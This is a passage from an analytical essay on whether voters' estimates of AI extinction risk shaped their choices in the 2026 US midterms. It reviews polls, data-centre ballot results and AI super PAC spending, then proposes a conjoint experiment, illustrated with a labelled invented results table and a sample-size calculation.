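Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation to abortion, where ending the constitutional right was unpopular but polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Consistent with this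 explanation, 74% of likely voters in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) expected AI to become a more important political issue.

A second possibility is that other problems feel more urgent. In the AP Voter Poll, taken around the midterms, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Voters who expect AI to cause extinction decades from now may reasonably give priority to immediate problems, such as paying this month's rent.

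Voters may also see no difference between the parties on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll from February and March in which 33% of registered voters said neither party was good on AI, 24% saw little difference between them, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Lawmakers' records suggest that the voters who saw little difference were partly right. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats.

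The similarity between the parties explains votes better than it explains priorities. Voters can call AI the most important issue in the country even if no candidate offers to do anything about it, so this similarity doesn't obviously explain why only 6% put AI in their top two issues.

Pollsters could test the other two explanations with small changes to a survey. If the danger seems too theoretical, people who expect extinction within 20 years should prioritise AI more than people who give the same probability but a later date. If people care about AI but rank other issues higher, asking for five top issues instead of two should strengthen the link between extinction estimates and choosing AI as a priority. If neither happens, many of the 27% may not have held a firm belief about extinction.

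### Polls and experiments about candidates

A poll that Public First ran for POLITICO in April 2026 comes closest to a candidate test. Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of POLITICO's article, says respondents chose between hypothetical candidates backed by different campaign groups. They were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. They also leaned towards an environmental group, so some of them may prefer any group that promises protection to one that promises deregulation. The article compares Harris and Trump voters on some questions but does not break down the match-ups by extinction estimate, worry or distrust of AI companies.

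Naming each candidate's backers also gave respondents information that few voters have. Only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates).

Voters may dislike campaign money from the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an October 2026 poll, voters in key states saw it as more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). The obvious explanation is distrust of the companies, which someone who thinks extinction impossible might share. The headline result combines all respondents, so it can't show whether distrust or fear of extinction matters more.

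Other polls measure policy support among voters in competitive races. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both surveys, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. The institute's summary does not report how many respondents would change their vote over the issue or break down the answers by extinction estimate, worry or distrust.

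Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, also moves from beliefs to votes, using a September survey of 1,000 registered voters. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Expecting so little control is close to a belief about catastrophe, so comparing that answer with voting intention would have been useful. The article gives only the totals, and its suggestion that the issue could affect the midterms is a guess.

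Choice experiments could provide firmer evidence, but Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents choose between regulatory proposals rather than candidates. Before each set of choices, they asked respondents whether AI would affect them personally in the area of life those choices concerned, and whether the effect would be good or bad. A similar experiment with candidates could first ask respondents to estimate extinction risk. No published experiment seems to have tested the link between those estimates and votes.

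### What the 2026 midterms can show

The clearest results were in local ballot measures, where opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41. Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. But these were direct votes on a policy, so they don't show that anyone chose a candidate because of AI. Many opponents were also concerned about electricity bills and water.

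Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% preferred no new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with safeguards on AI, 38% preferred none. The safeguards included help for displaced workers and protections against extreme risks, so this 19-point drop can't be attributed to fear of extinction.

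CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty may have mattered more to them, or their own candidates may have turned against data centres too. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that both parties were attacking data centres, and that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning them.

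Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argues that this made it hard for Democrats to stand out. It acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. This is weak evidence either way, because candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the message.

Counting defeated incumbents is no more informative. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) had AI booster records. But Republicans did badly overall, and the figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

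Campaign spending points in several directions:

- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with support from crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.
- Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who support AI and data centre regulation, won all six races in which it spent money, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.
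- Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York, lost a Democratic primary in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says that the two main AI super PAC networks had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him.

Committees choose which races to enter, and a group that mostly supported Democrats would have done well in 2026 whatever voters thought of AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a library of more than 175 advertisements from AI industry super PACs, most of which did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded more modestly from the June primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic", which does not show that candidates gain votes by doing so.

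No published result from the midterms seems to relate votes to extinction estimates, worry about AI or distrust of AI companies. Even Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose newsletter comes from an organisation concerned with AI risk, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

### What a candidate test needs

Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, offer a model. Immediately after the 2022 midterms, they ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between candidates whose positions the researchers vary at random. They judged how important an issue was by how strongly people's choices responded to agreeing or disagreeing with a candidate on it. In its simplest form:

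importance of an issue = share choosing a candidate who agrees with them − share choosing one who disagrees

This method measures priority without asking people what matters to them. Suppose researchers apply it to AI by showing voters pairs of candidates, one who supports a pause and one who opposes it. The candidates' positions on prices, immigration and health care vary at random. The invented results below cover only voters who want a pause.

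| Extinction estimate | Choose the candidate who supports a pause | Choose the candidate who opposes it | Importance of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 5% or more | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

Everyone in these two groups supports a pause, so a policy poll would show no difference between them. But the issue affects the votes of people with higher estimates three times as much.

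Randomizing the candidates' positions ensures that their other policies don't explain this result. It does not make the two groups of voters alike, so the analyst still has to control for worry and distrust:

support for the pro-pause candidate = a + b × estimate + c × worry + d × distrust

If *b* is clearly above zero in a sample that includes opponents of a pause, people's risk estimates help predict their votes even after controlling for worry and distrust. Running the same model only on people who want a pause would show whether their estimates predict how much weight they give a pause when they vote.

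Researchers should ask for the estimate, as a percentage, at least a week before the candidate choices, so that respondents don't adjust their choices to fit their estimate. Candidates should differ on AI in only some of the pairs, so that the study's topic isn't obvious.

The candidates' parties need to vary as well. Pairs from the same party resemble a primary, where AI is most likely to affect votes. Pairs from different parties resemble a general election, where the CBS News result suggests that many voters would stay with their own party. If a candidate's position on the pause affected choices only in same-party pairs, campaigners would have reason to focus on primaries.

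Such a study need not be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 54% and 62%, with the usual 5% limit on false positives, the number of choices needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.08² ≈ 600

If each person sees six pairs and the candidates differ on AI in three of them, that would require about 200 people in each group, or somewhat more because the same person's choices tend to be similar. Detecting a gap of three points instead of eight would take about 1,400 people in each group, and separating the risk estimate from worry and distrust would take even more.

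Even a clear result would apply only to voters who know where the candidates stand, and in a real election many don't. Researchers could interview the same people again after the next election to ask how they voted and whether they knew the candidates' positions on AI. As a cheaper first step, exit pollsters could ask a random half of voters how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. They would then have to compare voters of the same party, because comparing all voters by their estimates would mix the effect of the estimate with the reasons people are Democrats or Republicans.
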